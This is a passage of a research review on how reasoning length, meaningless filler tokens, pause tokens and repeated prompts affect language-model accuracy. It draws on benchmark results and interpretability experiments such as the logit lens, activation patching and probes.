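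The content account can explain this too. For example, GPT-4 might merge "Mark spent $50" and "he has 85 − 50 = 35 left" into "he has 85 − 10 × 5 = 35 left". A reader loses no information, but a model that imitates the merged version has to multiply and subtract in one step, without first writing down the 50. Such compression therefore removes places to store intermediate results as well as tokens. Supporting the pure added-computation account would require showing that the same number of uninformative tokens helps as much as the written-out steps, which Jin and colleagues did not test.

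The evidence that prompting for more steps often helped the models of the time is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why. The finding also partly held up in a stricter test, in which Wang and Reid checked that short and long versions of a solution had the same content. The long version usually helped, though typically by only one to four points.

### Newer models

Worked examples have since become much less useful. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested models such as the Qwen2.5 series and found that most did at least as well on maths with only an instruction to reason step by step as they did with examples. Choosing the examples with the most steps, as Fu and colleagues had, improved scores by at most about 0.2 points. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B still benefited from examples. The newer ones seemed to make little use of them,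 since randomly replacing half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX" hardly affected the largest Qwen2.5 model.

Cheng and colleagues also found that a common way of scoring GSM8K had made examples look more useful than they were. The scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer, but models given no examples often put their answer in a box and kept writing. With examples, models finished in the expected format, so their scores rose even though their reasoning did not improve. Jin and colleagues' program took the first part of the output that fitted the expected format, and some of the gains they reported may have arisen in a similar way.

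Long worked examples can make reasoning models less accurate. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) looked up problems similar to each test question and put them in the prompt with full solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one such example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The models tended to treat the new problem as if it were the example. In one case, a model copied the idea of splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18 from its example, and applied it to a question about divisibility by 22, where it didn't help.

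*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports that prompting with worked examples or a step-by-step instruction still improves reasoning models in most cases, and that a single example works best. Without such prompting, the models went back over their own work hundreds of times per question on hard datasets, and prompting reduced this. A longer prompt can therefore lead to less reasoning and a better answer, the opposite of what happened with GPT-3.5. Researchers have to change or measure the model's own chain to learn how reasoning length affects accuracy.

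## Replacing reasoning with meaningless tokens: effects on accuracy

Replacing a model's entire chain of thought with filler, such as a row of dots, is the most direct test of whether added computation alone explains the effect of reasoning length on accuracy. Extra steps in a worked example nearly always add some content as well as computation, so their effects are harder to attribute to computation alone.

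A full test needs three measurements on the same questions: accuracy with no chain of thought, with filler, and with written reasoning. The share of the benefit that filler recovers is then

(filler − none) / (written − none).

If added computation alone explains why reasoning improves accuracy, filler tokens should produce nearly all of the same improvement, as long as the filler is about as long as the reasoning and doesn't disrupt the model. If only the content of the reasoning matters, filler should produce none of it. Most experimenters have measured only the effect of filler, which can show that extra computation helps but not how much of the benefit of reasoning it explains.

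### Early tests, and models trained to pause

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a 175-billion-parameter assistant model's reasoning with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest of 100 chains of reasoning it had written for the same question. Accuracy did not rise on any of eight multiple-choice tasks. However, written reasoning itself added less than five percentage points on seven of the tasks, and lowered accuracy on one of those. Most of the evidence that dots don't help therefore comes from the eighth task, a set of algebra problems called AQuA, where reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. Pfau and colleagues note that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 also did no better with filler tokens on common benchmarks.

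Those models had never been taught to use such tokens. *Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) tested models that were trained to use them. Pause tokens were inserted throughout the pretraining text, at 10% of positions, and each model was then fine-tuned on a task with 10 or 50 pauses between question and answer. On eight of nine tasks, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than the same model trained normally. The gain was 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer has to be found in a passage, but only one point on GSM8K, from 7.5% to 8.5%. Adding pauses only during fine-tuning gave smaller gains on about five tasks and lowered accuracy on GSM8K.

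Training with pauses might improve a model for reasons other than extra computation at answer time. In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on one number pattern and then on another. Its final prediction error on the old pattern was about a quarter as large when the new training text contained pauses, and it learned the new pattern equally well either way. They argue that pauses partly protect what a model already knows. This protection can't easily explain all of Goyal and colleagues' earlier result, because a model they trained with pauses in pretraining and none afterwards clearly improved on only two tasks. Accuracy also declined gradually when they gave a pause-trained model fewer pauses at answer time.

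The gains from pausing may not justify the extra computation. *Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (2026) compares pausing throughout pretraining with using the same machine time to train on more text. Pausing gave a prediction error of 2.867, compared with 2.872 for training on more text, but it did slightly worse under a stricter count of the arithmetic involved.

The largest early gains came from tasks built to suit filler. Pfau and colleagues trained a transformer with only four layers to say whether any three items in a list add up to zero. With lists of 12 items it reached 100% with dots and 66% without, which is close to guessing. But half of its training data spelled out the sums of all the pairs. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% on slightly longer lists, no better than with no dots at all, and models that saw more natural, sequential reasoning also failed to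 use the dots. On a second task, accuracy was 78.7% with nothing between question and answer, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps, so filler recovered about 91% of the benefit. (The filler on that task repeated part of the question, so it was not quite meaningless.)

So a transformer can learn to use filler, but it looked unlikely that one would do so from ordinary text.

### Recent models benefit without special training

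In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that many recent models solve maths problems more accurately when the prompt includes filler tokens or repeats the problem. His *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* uses two sets of problems. The first has 3,000 generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. The second has 907 mostly easy competition problems, about 600 of them from an American middle-school contest and most of the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. One competition problem asks in how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the correct answer, 7 × 5 × 3 = 105, without writing out any reasoning, when the prompt contained the question five times.

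Each prompt starts with ten problems with answers but no reasoning. The new problem comes next, followed by either filler (usually the numbers from 1 up to some limit) or more copies of the problem. With Claude models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to continue with a number.

On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 got 45.2% right with no filler, 51.0% after the numbers from 1 to 300, and 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Filler therefore recovered

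(51.0 − 45.2) / (90.6 − 45.2) = 5.8 / 45.4 ≈ 13%

of the benefit. The filler was much shorter than the reasoning could be, so one might suspect that the model simply needed more of it. But counting to 1,000 gave 51.5% and counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%, which puts the share between 11% and 14%. To rescue the pure account, one would have to say that long filler disrupts the model badly enough to cost it 40 points, even though the model does better with that filler than without it. That isn't credible. On these problems, extra room explains a small part of what reasoning does, and most of the benefit depends on what the model writes.

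The small gain from filler does seem to be real. The difference between 45% and 51% is far larger than chance would produce on the same 907 problems. The choice of filler doesn't matter much here, since repeated dots gave 50% and 300 words of lorem ipsum gave 51%. A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that telling the model it had extra space to process the problem might itself be raising accuracy. Greenblatt tested this and found that accuracy was 45.8% when he kept that statement but removed the filler, and 51.1% when he kept the filler but called it a distraction.

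Results for other models vary widely. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the added text. For competition problems, the filler counts to 300 and the problem appears five times. For arithmetic, the filler counts to 100 and the problem appears ten times.

| Model | Competition, filler | Competition, repeated problem | Arithmetic, filler | Arithmetic, repeated problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
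| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 → 51.0 | 45.2 → 51.2 | 46.8 → 58.7 | 46.8 → 59.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1 → 38.0 | 35.1 → 39.4 | 36.8 → 42.5 | 36.8 → 42.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 → 53.3 | 47.1 → 53.7 | 53.2 → 31.8 | 53.2 → 68.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 → 46.1 | 39.4 → 46.9 | 43.2 → 56.8 | 43.2 → 60.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 → 29.1 | 27.0 → 31.0 | 25.0 → 26.2 | 25.0 → 33.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 → 30.4 | 28.2 → 29.8 | 16.7 → 18.0 | 16.7 → 17.2 |
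| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 → 32.7 | 31.6 → 35.8 | 16.2 → 15.0 | 16.2 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 → 16.9 | 16.6 → 16.5 | 10.5 → 10.3 | 10.5 → 10.8 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o showed no gain in accuracy either, which fits the negative results of 2023. The oldest model with a measurable gain is Claude 3 Opus, which improved when the problem was repeated, so the ability went unnoticed for well over a year.

Gemini 3 Pro reacted unlike any other model in the table. Counting to 100 cut its accuracy on arithmetic from 53.2% to 31.8%, while repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%. Counting helped on competition problems, however. The small numbers in the count may get mixed up with those in the sums, but that is only a guess. Extra tokens made the model much worse or much better depending on their content, which is inconsistent with the strict version of the added-computation account unless the difference in length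 explains it.

### What happens when filler gets very long

On arithmetic, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 46.8% with no filler to 56.5% when the filler counted to 30 and 58.7% at 100, then fell to 57.5% at 300 and 55.5% at 1,000. The drop from the peak is small, about 19 answers if the test used a subset of 600 problems, as the percentages suggest. Other models also declined. Sonnet 4.5 fell from 42.5% at 100 to 39.2% at 1,000, and GPT-4.1 fell from 15.8% with no filler to 11.0% at 1,000. Opus 4 stayed at 55.0% between 100 and 1,000, but its accuracy on the competition problems fell once the filler was long enough.

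Mistakes in the written steps can't explain this kind of decline, because the model writes no steps. Attention may get worse at finding the question as irrelevant text accumulates, or the cause may be that a thousand consecutive numbers are unusual in a prompt. Length alone seems a poor explanation. Forty copies of an arithmetic problem also come to well over a thousand tokens by a rough count, yet Opus 4.5 scored 59.9% with them, almost the same as its best score of 60.4% with ten copies.

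Opus 4.5 also remains far more accurate after the decline than with no filler.

### Repeating the question

Repeating the question also helps because each word in the copy can draw on the whole question, whereas a model processes the first words of the original without access to the later ones. This benefit has little to do with room for calculation, and copies of the question aren't strictly filler.

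*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested the effect of repeating the prompt on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. On a task that asks for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. The model first reads the list without knowing which name it needs, and repeating the prompt lets it read the list again with that knowledge.

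Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length, as a control, did not improve accuracy. This is mostly consistent with Greenblatt's results, because the tests date from early 2025 and used models such as GPT-4o, which gained nothing from filler in his tests either. The prompt also included an instruction to ignore the padding.

Filler and repetition help Opus 4.5 by nearly the same amount, and the reason is less clear. If repetition helped only by letting the model reread the problem, filler should help less. Both may give the strongest models the same extra room for computation, while rereading also helps models that can't make use of filler. That would fit Qwen3-235B, which gained four points on competition problems from repetition and about one from filler.

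### Open-weight models and other kinds of task

Kaley Brauer and colleagues, in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger gains in open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. They put filler in five worked examples as well as after the question, and used tasks with a clear intermediate result. In one task, the model adds a number to a numerical fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. In another, it gives the last letter of a capital city's name, and must first identify the city. In a third, it solves a small system of equations, such as "if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?"

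With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on adding a number to a recalled fact, from 61% to 70% on last letters, and from 31% to 61% on the equations. Kimi K2 rose from 18% to 36% on the equations. DeepSeek gained much less when it had to add two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, rising only from 21% to 24%. The equations have to be solved in order, so filler can evidently help with sequential problems that are short enough to fit into the model's layers, even though it adds no serial depth.

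Two further results suggest that the model works on the question at the filler positions. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected if the model uses these positions to work on a question it has already read. Baherwani and colleagues found nearly the same with Opus 4.5 on four-digit multiplication, where filler after the question raised accuracy from 71.8% to 80.7% and filler before it raised accuracy only to 73.4%. On questions that add a number to a fact, DeepSeek scored about ten points lower with scrambled counting or alphabet sequences than with orderly ones, so the filler has to be something the model can pass over easily.

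In one setting, Baherwani and colleagues still saw a gain after blocking the filler positions from reading anything before them. Those positions could not help work on the question, so some gains must come from something other than extra computation on it.

Baherwani and colleagues tested the widest range, with 13 models and 17 kinds of filler, including digits of pi, fruit and American states. With ten examples in the prompt, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic like Greenblatt's, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained seven percentage points on multiplication but nothing on arithmetic. GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B did not improve significantly on either. But every kind of filler helped Qwen3-235B on a different task, counting the variables in a piece of code.

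Training Qwen3-235B to use filler tokens, whether by imitation or by reinforcement learning, produced no benefit that lasted into testing. Nobody has yet explained how the models that do benefit from filler learned to do so.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how hard the task is for the model. Filler helps when the model can solve some of the problems without reasoning, but not nearly all of them. Baherwani and colleagues chose four-digit multiplication because most models already solve over 90% of three-digit problems without reasoning and can't solve five-digit ones. With filler, DeepSeek V3 gained about two points on Greenblatt's competition problems and thirty on the equations, a difference that could reflect either difficulty or the type of task. The average gain over many benchmarks, most of them too easy or too hard, could easily be near zero even if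 filler helped on some of them.

The effect of filler also depends on the examples in the prompt. On multiplication, the kinds of filler that lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy most with no examples raised it most with five or ten. In one set of runs, 13 of the 17 kinds lowered accuracy with no examples, and all 17 raised it with ten. Examples that contain filler show the model that it can skip over the filler and give a short answer. Early experiments without such examples may have missed a benefit for this reason, although GPT-4 gained nothing even with ten.

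Accuracy also depends on where the model is hosted. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication without filler when Baherwani and colleagues ran it themselves, and 99.3% on the same problems through a commercial provider. That gap is larger than most of the gains from filler, so comparisons between different setups are weak evidence of filler's effect.

The most serious problem is that models often reason in writing when told not to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Dean Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons between reasoning and answering directly, and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. They then told 29 open-weight models to give only a final answer and never to show any working, but a third of the answers were still longer than 16 tokens. Not all of these longer answers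 contained reasoning, but well over half of those on the two maths benchmarks did.

Requesting a direct answer without forcing one shrinks the apparent benefit of reasoning, which inflates the share of that benefit that filler seems to recover. On competition maths, Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points from written reasoning when the direct answer was only requested. It gained 16.0 points when Ariel and colleagues forced a direct answer by starting the model's answer for it and cutting the output short. If filler had added two points in both cases, it would seem to explain 74% of the benefit of reasoning in the first case and about 13% in the second.

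Greenblatt's figures for Claude avoid most of this, since he started the answer himself. His figures for OpenAI and Google models are less reliable, because their interfaces don't let the experimenter start the reply, and he could only put "Answer:" at the end of the question. Putting solved examples in the prompt also helps. In Ariel and colleagues' tests, five examples cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 44% to 4%.

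Discarding the answers that contain reasoning doesn't solve the problem either, because it creates a selection effect by changing which questions count towards the average. Suppose that a model answering directly gets 90% of 50 easy problems right and 10% of 50 hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 50%. If it writes out its reasoning on 45 of the hard problems despite instructions not to, and the experimenter discards those answers, its accuracy on the remaining 55 problems is about 83%, though it hasn't become any better at answering directly.

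When Baherwani and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to write out the filler itself, it produced reasoning in about 60% of its answers. On the arithmetic problems it answered without reasoning, its accuracy was 67.4%. When they supplied the filler and started the answer, so that the model could hardly reason, accuracy was 57.0%. The ten-point difference was probably an artefact. Their most impressive result, a rise from 61.7% to 91.7% for Opus 4.6, is even less reliable. That model reasoned in writing about 90% of the time, and Anthropic's interface doesn't let users start its answer, so the second test couldn't be run on it.

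Having a model write its own filler doesn't always give misleading results. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to produce its own filler, and it did so in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. When they supplied the filler themselves and suppressed the model's reasoning, accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 31% to 46%.

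### The newest models

GPT-5.5 is among the newest models with published filler results. In Baherwani and colleagues' runs, it got 99.8% of the arithmetic problems and 98.5% of the multiplication problems right without filler, which left little room for improvement. With counting to 100 as filler, its multiplication score rose to 100%. The same selection effect may inflate these scores, since OpenAI doesn't let experimenters start the answer either. Experimenters would need harder problems to see whether filler still helps a model this strong.

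Researchers outside the companies may not be able to test how replacing reasoning with meaningless tokens affects the accuracy of current flagship models. Ariel and colleagues report that those of three leading developers no longer accept a request with reasoning switched off. The programmer Simon Willison noted in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 has five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and no way to turn reasoning off. At the lowest level, he got a drawing back with no visible reasoning, but an experimenter can't rely on that happening for every question. If such a model reasons before it answers, a row of dots in the prompt adds to its reasoning instead of replacing it.

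## What models compute at meaningless tokens

Filler makes some recent models more accurate, but accuracy figures don't show why. The model might be working on the question at the filler positions, or the extra tokens might change its behaviour in a way unrelated to the question. Researchers can investigate this in models with public weights, whose internal numbers they can read and alter. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer and colleagues found clear signs of work on the question in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Baherwani and colleagues found a gain in Qwen3-235B that such work can't explain.

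### Three ways to look inside a model

A transformer normally converts the numbers at a position into a prediction of the next token only after the last layer. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), does this at a middle layer to show which tokens the numbers are closest to at that point. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, the numbers at the word "Tower" are closest to "France", and "Paris" is third closest.

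The lens can miss information that doesn't match any single token, and its readings from early layers are unreliable. Even a clear reading doesn't prove that the model uses the value, since later layers may overwrite it.

Attention weights show how much each position draws on every earlier one, so tracing them can suggest the route that information takes. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) traces them for a multiple-choice question about the enzyme creatine kinase, which Gemma-3-4B answered correctly only with 16 blank spaces before the answer. In the middle layers, some of the spaces attended to the word "kinase", and at layer 23 of 34 they attended strongly to the correct option. This pattern suggests that the model reasoned at the spaces, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one question, and the same 16 spaces lowered Gemma's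 accuracy on the whole benchmark from 60.0% to 57.5%.

Researchers have to change a value to find out whether a model relies on it. In activation patching, they save some of the model's internal values from a run on one prompt and insert them into a run on another. Lincroft and colleagues used a model that completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". After they copied in the layer-20 values from "Tower", it answered "Paris".

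Brauer and colleagues copied the model's key-value cache entries from the filler dots after one question, the donor, to the dots after another, the target. The dots are the same in both prompts, so any effect must come from what the model stored there.

### From the question through the dots to the answer

When DeepSeek V3 is about to answer, 70–90% of its attention goes to the instructions and worked examples. Without filler, the question's share peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40 of 61. With dots as filler, the question's share at that layer falls to 3–4%, while ten dots receive 13% in total and a hundred receive 18%. The dots attend to the question in the middle layers, and later dots attend to earlier ones. Much of the information about the question therefore seems to reach the answer through the dots.

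The logit lens gives an idea of what the dots contain. When ten dots follow a question that asks for the sum of two atomic numbers, such as tungsten's (74) and carbon's (6), the first number shows up most strongly at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appears in the last layers just before the answer. Brauer and colleagues saw the same general pattern in Kimi K2, with counting as the filler, and with 50 dots. When the question asked for the last letter of a capital city, the city's name often appeared at the filler, in English or Chinese.

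When DeepSeek V3 gets one of these sums wrong, both atomic numbers still appear but the correct sum does not. The presence of both numbers suggests that the model recalled the facts and then failed to add them. The missing sum is not very informative by itself, because a model about to answer 79 when the correct sum is 80 will naturally show 79 in its last layers. The model's mistakes look similar without filler, so the failure to add is not specific to dots.

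### Moving one question's dots to another

The main transplant experiment used 500 pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. For example, the target might ask for the atomic number of silicon plus 62, which is 76, and the donor for Mozart's age at death plus 62, which is 97. If the model did not use the dots, transplanting them from the donor to the target would change nothing. With 100 dots, the transplant raised the donor's answer from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of likely tokens. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of all pairs, and in 22% of those where it had originally got the donor question right and the target question wrong.

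On systems of equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place across 409 pairs. The transplant changed the model's answer about 35% of the time, but changed it to the donor's answer only 6% of the time. Most of the changes just disrupted the calculation, which almost any interference might do. The donor's answer rising in rank is therefore better evidence that the model uses what it stored at the dots.

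Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the logit lens had found the right positions. On questions that add two atomic numbers, they moved only the 12 of 53 filler positions where the first number tended to show up. The donor's answer rose 65 places, almost as many as the 70 it rose when they moved all 53. Moving the other 41 raised it only 12 places and never produced the donor's answer.

Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, in a comment on his post *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens*, raised a problem with experiments of this type. A model could copy details of the question to the filler positions and solve the problem there instead of elsewhere. Interfering with the filler would then change the answer, even though the filler had added no computation. The transplant also doesn't show whether the dots carry Mozart's age or only his name, because it moves everything stored there,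 though the lens readings suggest the age.

The transplants show where some of the computation happens, but the case for extra computation also depends on the accuracy results. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the equations nearly doubled, but only when the filler came after the question. Such a large gain would be hard to explain if the model were only doing its usual computation in a different place.

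Pfau and colleagues had already found signs of extra computation in one of their small transformers, which they had trained to use 184 filler tokens. They froze everything except its final attention layer, then retrained that layer with limits on how many filler tokens it could use. Accuracy rose with the number of filler tokens available, which suggests that the later tokens held useful information the first few did not.

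### Dots compared with written steps

One of the equation problems takes four steps: 50 × 2 = 100, 100 − 21 = 79, 79 × 2 = 158 and 158 − 29 = 129. Brauer and colleagues averaged logit-lens readings over 500 such problems with no filler, with 25 dots and with written reasoning.

Without filler, the values appear one after another at the single position before the answer, with the starting values in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. When the filler is dots, the values appear in the same layer order but are spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it.

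The dots seem to let the model spread its ordinary single-pass calculation over more positions. All four steps still have to fit into one stack of layers, which agrees with the theory that filler adds width but no serial depth. It is less clear why spreading out the same steps should help so much. A single position may have too little capacity to find the right variables among the distracting ones and track several values at once.

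Part of the pattern for written reasoning is unavoidable, since a model about to write 79 must have 79 near the top of its predictions. More interestingly, the final answer, 129, also seems to appear only when the model gets to it. If the model had already solved the problem and wrote the steps only for show, we would expect 129 to appear much earlier. Brauer and colleagues caution that the comparison is visual and covers only one task, and they don't claim to show that the model uses two different algorithms.

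### A gain that doesn't depend on the question

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether filler still helps when the model can't use the question at the filler positions. Without worked examples, Qwen3-235B got 57.3% of four-digit multiplications right with no filler and 60.9% with counting as filler. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, accuracy was 60.7%. Almost all of the gain remained, even though the model couldn't multiply the numbers at those positions.

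In another set of runs, accuracy was 41.8% without filler, 47.2% with it, and 48.8% with the filler blocked. The size of the gain is uncertain because accuracy without filler was 15 points lower than in the earlier runs, on what appears to be the same test. But blocking the filler didn't remove the gain in either set of runs. It also didn't remove the smaller gain from random numbers when the prompt included ten worked examples.

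One possible explanation is that filler changes how the model distributes its attention. The weights at each position add up to 100%, so if filler takes 5%, everything else has to share the remaining 95%. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, describe the effect as

new attention output = λ × old attention output + a shift,

where λ is the share left for the original tokens and the shift comes from the filler. They put long rows of slashes before the question, where the slashes can't use it, and maths scores still rose slightly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, went from 72.3% to 74.6% on the MATH-500 benchmark. They then got similar gains with no added tokens by pushing some near-zero numbers in the model's first layer away from zero. Extra processing can't explain a gain that appears without extra tokens.

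Filler after the question also puts the answer further from the question, which may change how the model handles the question. Or the filler may change the model's style of answering. Lists of animals, for example, made Qwen3.5-397B abandon the short answer format. A reader of Sachan's post suggested that strange text can push a chatbot out of habits it learned in training. When he asked GPT-3.5 for a poem that doesn't rhyme, it succeeded in one of six attempts. When he put about 30 lines of the letter "a" before the request, it succeeded in four of five. Eleven poems are too few to prove much, but they illustrate how filler could improve results without helping the model calculate anything.

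### Patching and probing Qwen3-235B

Qwen3-235B may also do some useful computation at filler tokens. On a different task, counting the variables in a piece of code, filler made of animal names helped the model much more than Fibonacci numbers did. Baherwani and colleagues transplanted the model's activations from the animal names to the Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time. Transplants at layers 0 to 30 recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy. The figure fell to 40% at layer 60, and from layer 70 on the transplants slightly reduced accuracy.

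They conclude that the benefit arises in early layers, but the early transplants are weak evidence for this. At layer 0, a position holds little more than the token itself, so a transplant there is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names. It would recover most of the difference regardless of which layers did the useful computation. The later transplants are more informative, because they suggest that the model has finished using the filler by about layer 70.

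Baherwani and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas for predicting the correct answer from the model's internal numbers at the filler. At layer 0 the probe did no better than chance (20%). By layer 75 it was right 70% of the time with animal names, compared with 55% with Fibonacci numbers and 56% with no filler. Information about the answer therefore seems to build up at the animal names across the layers. But a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so this doesn't show that the build-up causes the gain.

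### Which gains count as added computation

A gain from filler tokens should count as added computation on the question only if it depends on the filler positions having access to the question. The gains of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 are the strongest candidates. They appear only when the filler comes after the question, the filler positions contain values needed to answer it, and in DeepSeek V3, changing what is stored there changes the answer.

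Much of Claude Opus 4.5's gain probably comes from added computation too, although outsiders can't inspect its internal numbers. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised its arithmetic accuracy by 6.7 points, while repeating it before the question lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. This comparison is an imperfect test, because only filler after the question separates the question from the answer, and that separation might itself affect accuracy.

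Qwen3-235B's gain on multiplication isn't evidence that the model works on the question at the meaningless tokens, at least where the gain remains after those tokens are blocked from attending to the question. The gains from slashes before the question aren't evidence of this either. Qwen3-235B's gain from animal names on the code task may or may not come from such work, since Baherwani and colleagues ran the blocking test only on multiplication. DeepSeek V3's gain on equations is the stronger case, and the same test would be a good check on it. If the model uses the dots to work on the question, most of that gain should disappear when the dots can't attend to the question.

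## Comparing long and short answers to the same question

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so if it answers the same question twenty times, it writes twenty different chains of thought. The longest is often two or three times as long as the shortest. Researchers can sort these chains by length and check whether shorter or longer ones reach the right answer more often, without adding filler or rewriting anything.

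### Why the question has to stay the same

A simpler method is to compare all the right answers on a benchmark with all the wrong ones. Su, Healey and colleagues did this in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), using two small reasoning models on MATH, a set of competition problems. Wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right answers fewer than 3,000. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong reasoning chain was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark.

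Models write more on hard questions and also get them wrong more often, so difficulty alone could make longer answers less accurate, even if length did no harm. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, length separates right answers from wrong ones about as well in ordinary language models as in reasoning models, which suggests that length mostly tracks difficulty. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, found that a small fact-checking model was most accurate when its reasoning was of medium length. They warn that length isn't the cause, because harder claims also lead to longer reasoning.

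Pooling questions can also hide a pattern. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data on people solving visual puzzles. On the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones. But people also spent longer on hard puzzles, which they solved less often. These two effects nearly cancelled out, so time seemed barely related to success in the pooled data.

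### The shortest and the longest of twenty chains

The best-known comparison of long and short answers to the same question is *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, by Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025). They had four reasoning models answer each question 20 times, then measured accuracy using each question's shortest reasoning chain, its longest, or one picked at random. The questions came from three maths competitions with 30 problems each and from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

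| Model | Maths, shortest | Maths, random | Maths, longest | Science, shortest | Science, random | Science, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

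On maths, the shortest chains were 2.2 to 15.7 points more accurate than randomly chosen ones. The longest chains were less accurate than random ones in every comparison. Hassid and colleagues report that gap as 5.4 to 18.8 points, but their figures for DeepSeek-R1 on maths give 19.3.

The evidence against the longest chains is much stronger than the evidence for the shortest. Each score for the shortest chains depends on a single chain per problem, so QwQ's gain of 2.2 points amounts to two problems out of 90. On AIME 2025, one of the three competitions, QwQ's shortest chains scored 66.7%, compared with 72.3% for randomly chosen ones. With the longest chains, each model solved between 11 and 17 fewer of the 90 problems.

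Hassid and colleagues left out reasoning chains that were unfinished at the limit of 32,768 tokens, because these often loop forever. Counting them as wrong would have made long reasoning look even worse.

A different count gives a similar result. Shrivastava and colleagues looked at AIME 2025 problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and found that in 72% of them the longer response was more likely to be the wrong one (cited in Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*). If length were unrelated to correctness, the figure should be about 50%.

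### A peak at moderate length

Su and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and calculated accuracy separately for each length rank, from shortest to longest, because comparing only the extremes could miss a peak in between. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was most accurate with its second-shortest answers on MATH and its fourth-shortest on GSM8K. DeepScaleR, a further-trained version of that model, was most accurate with its shortest answers on MATH and its second-shortest on GSM8K. Accuracy peaked among the five shortest answers in all four cases, though the shortest answers were not always the most accurate.

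The decline in accuracy among the longest answers is harder to interpret here, because Su and colleagues capped answers at about 8,000 tokens. Wrong answers on MATH averaged over 6,000 tokens, so many of the longest were probably cut off before the model could give a final answer. The decline may therefore partly reflect the cap rather than the effect of longer reasoning.

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 a much higher limit of 32,000 tokens and sampled 50 chains for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. They divided each problem's range of lengths into five bins. Averaged over the problems, accuracy rose with length and then fell, though the pattern was clearer on some problems than on others. They later found the same pattern for Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b. The chains from gpt-oss-120b are much shorter and contain little of the constant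 rechecking seen in those from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, so the peak doesn't seem to depend on rechecking.

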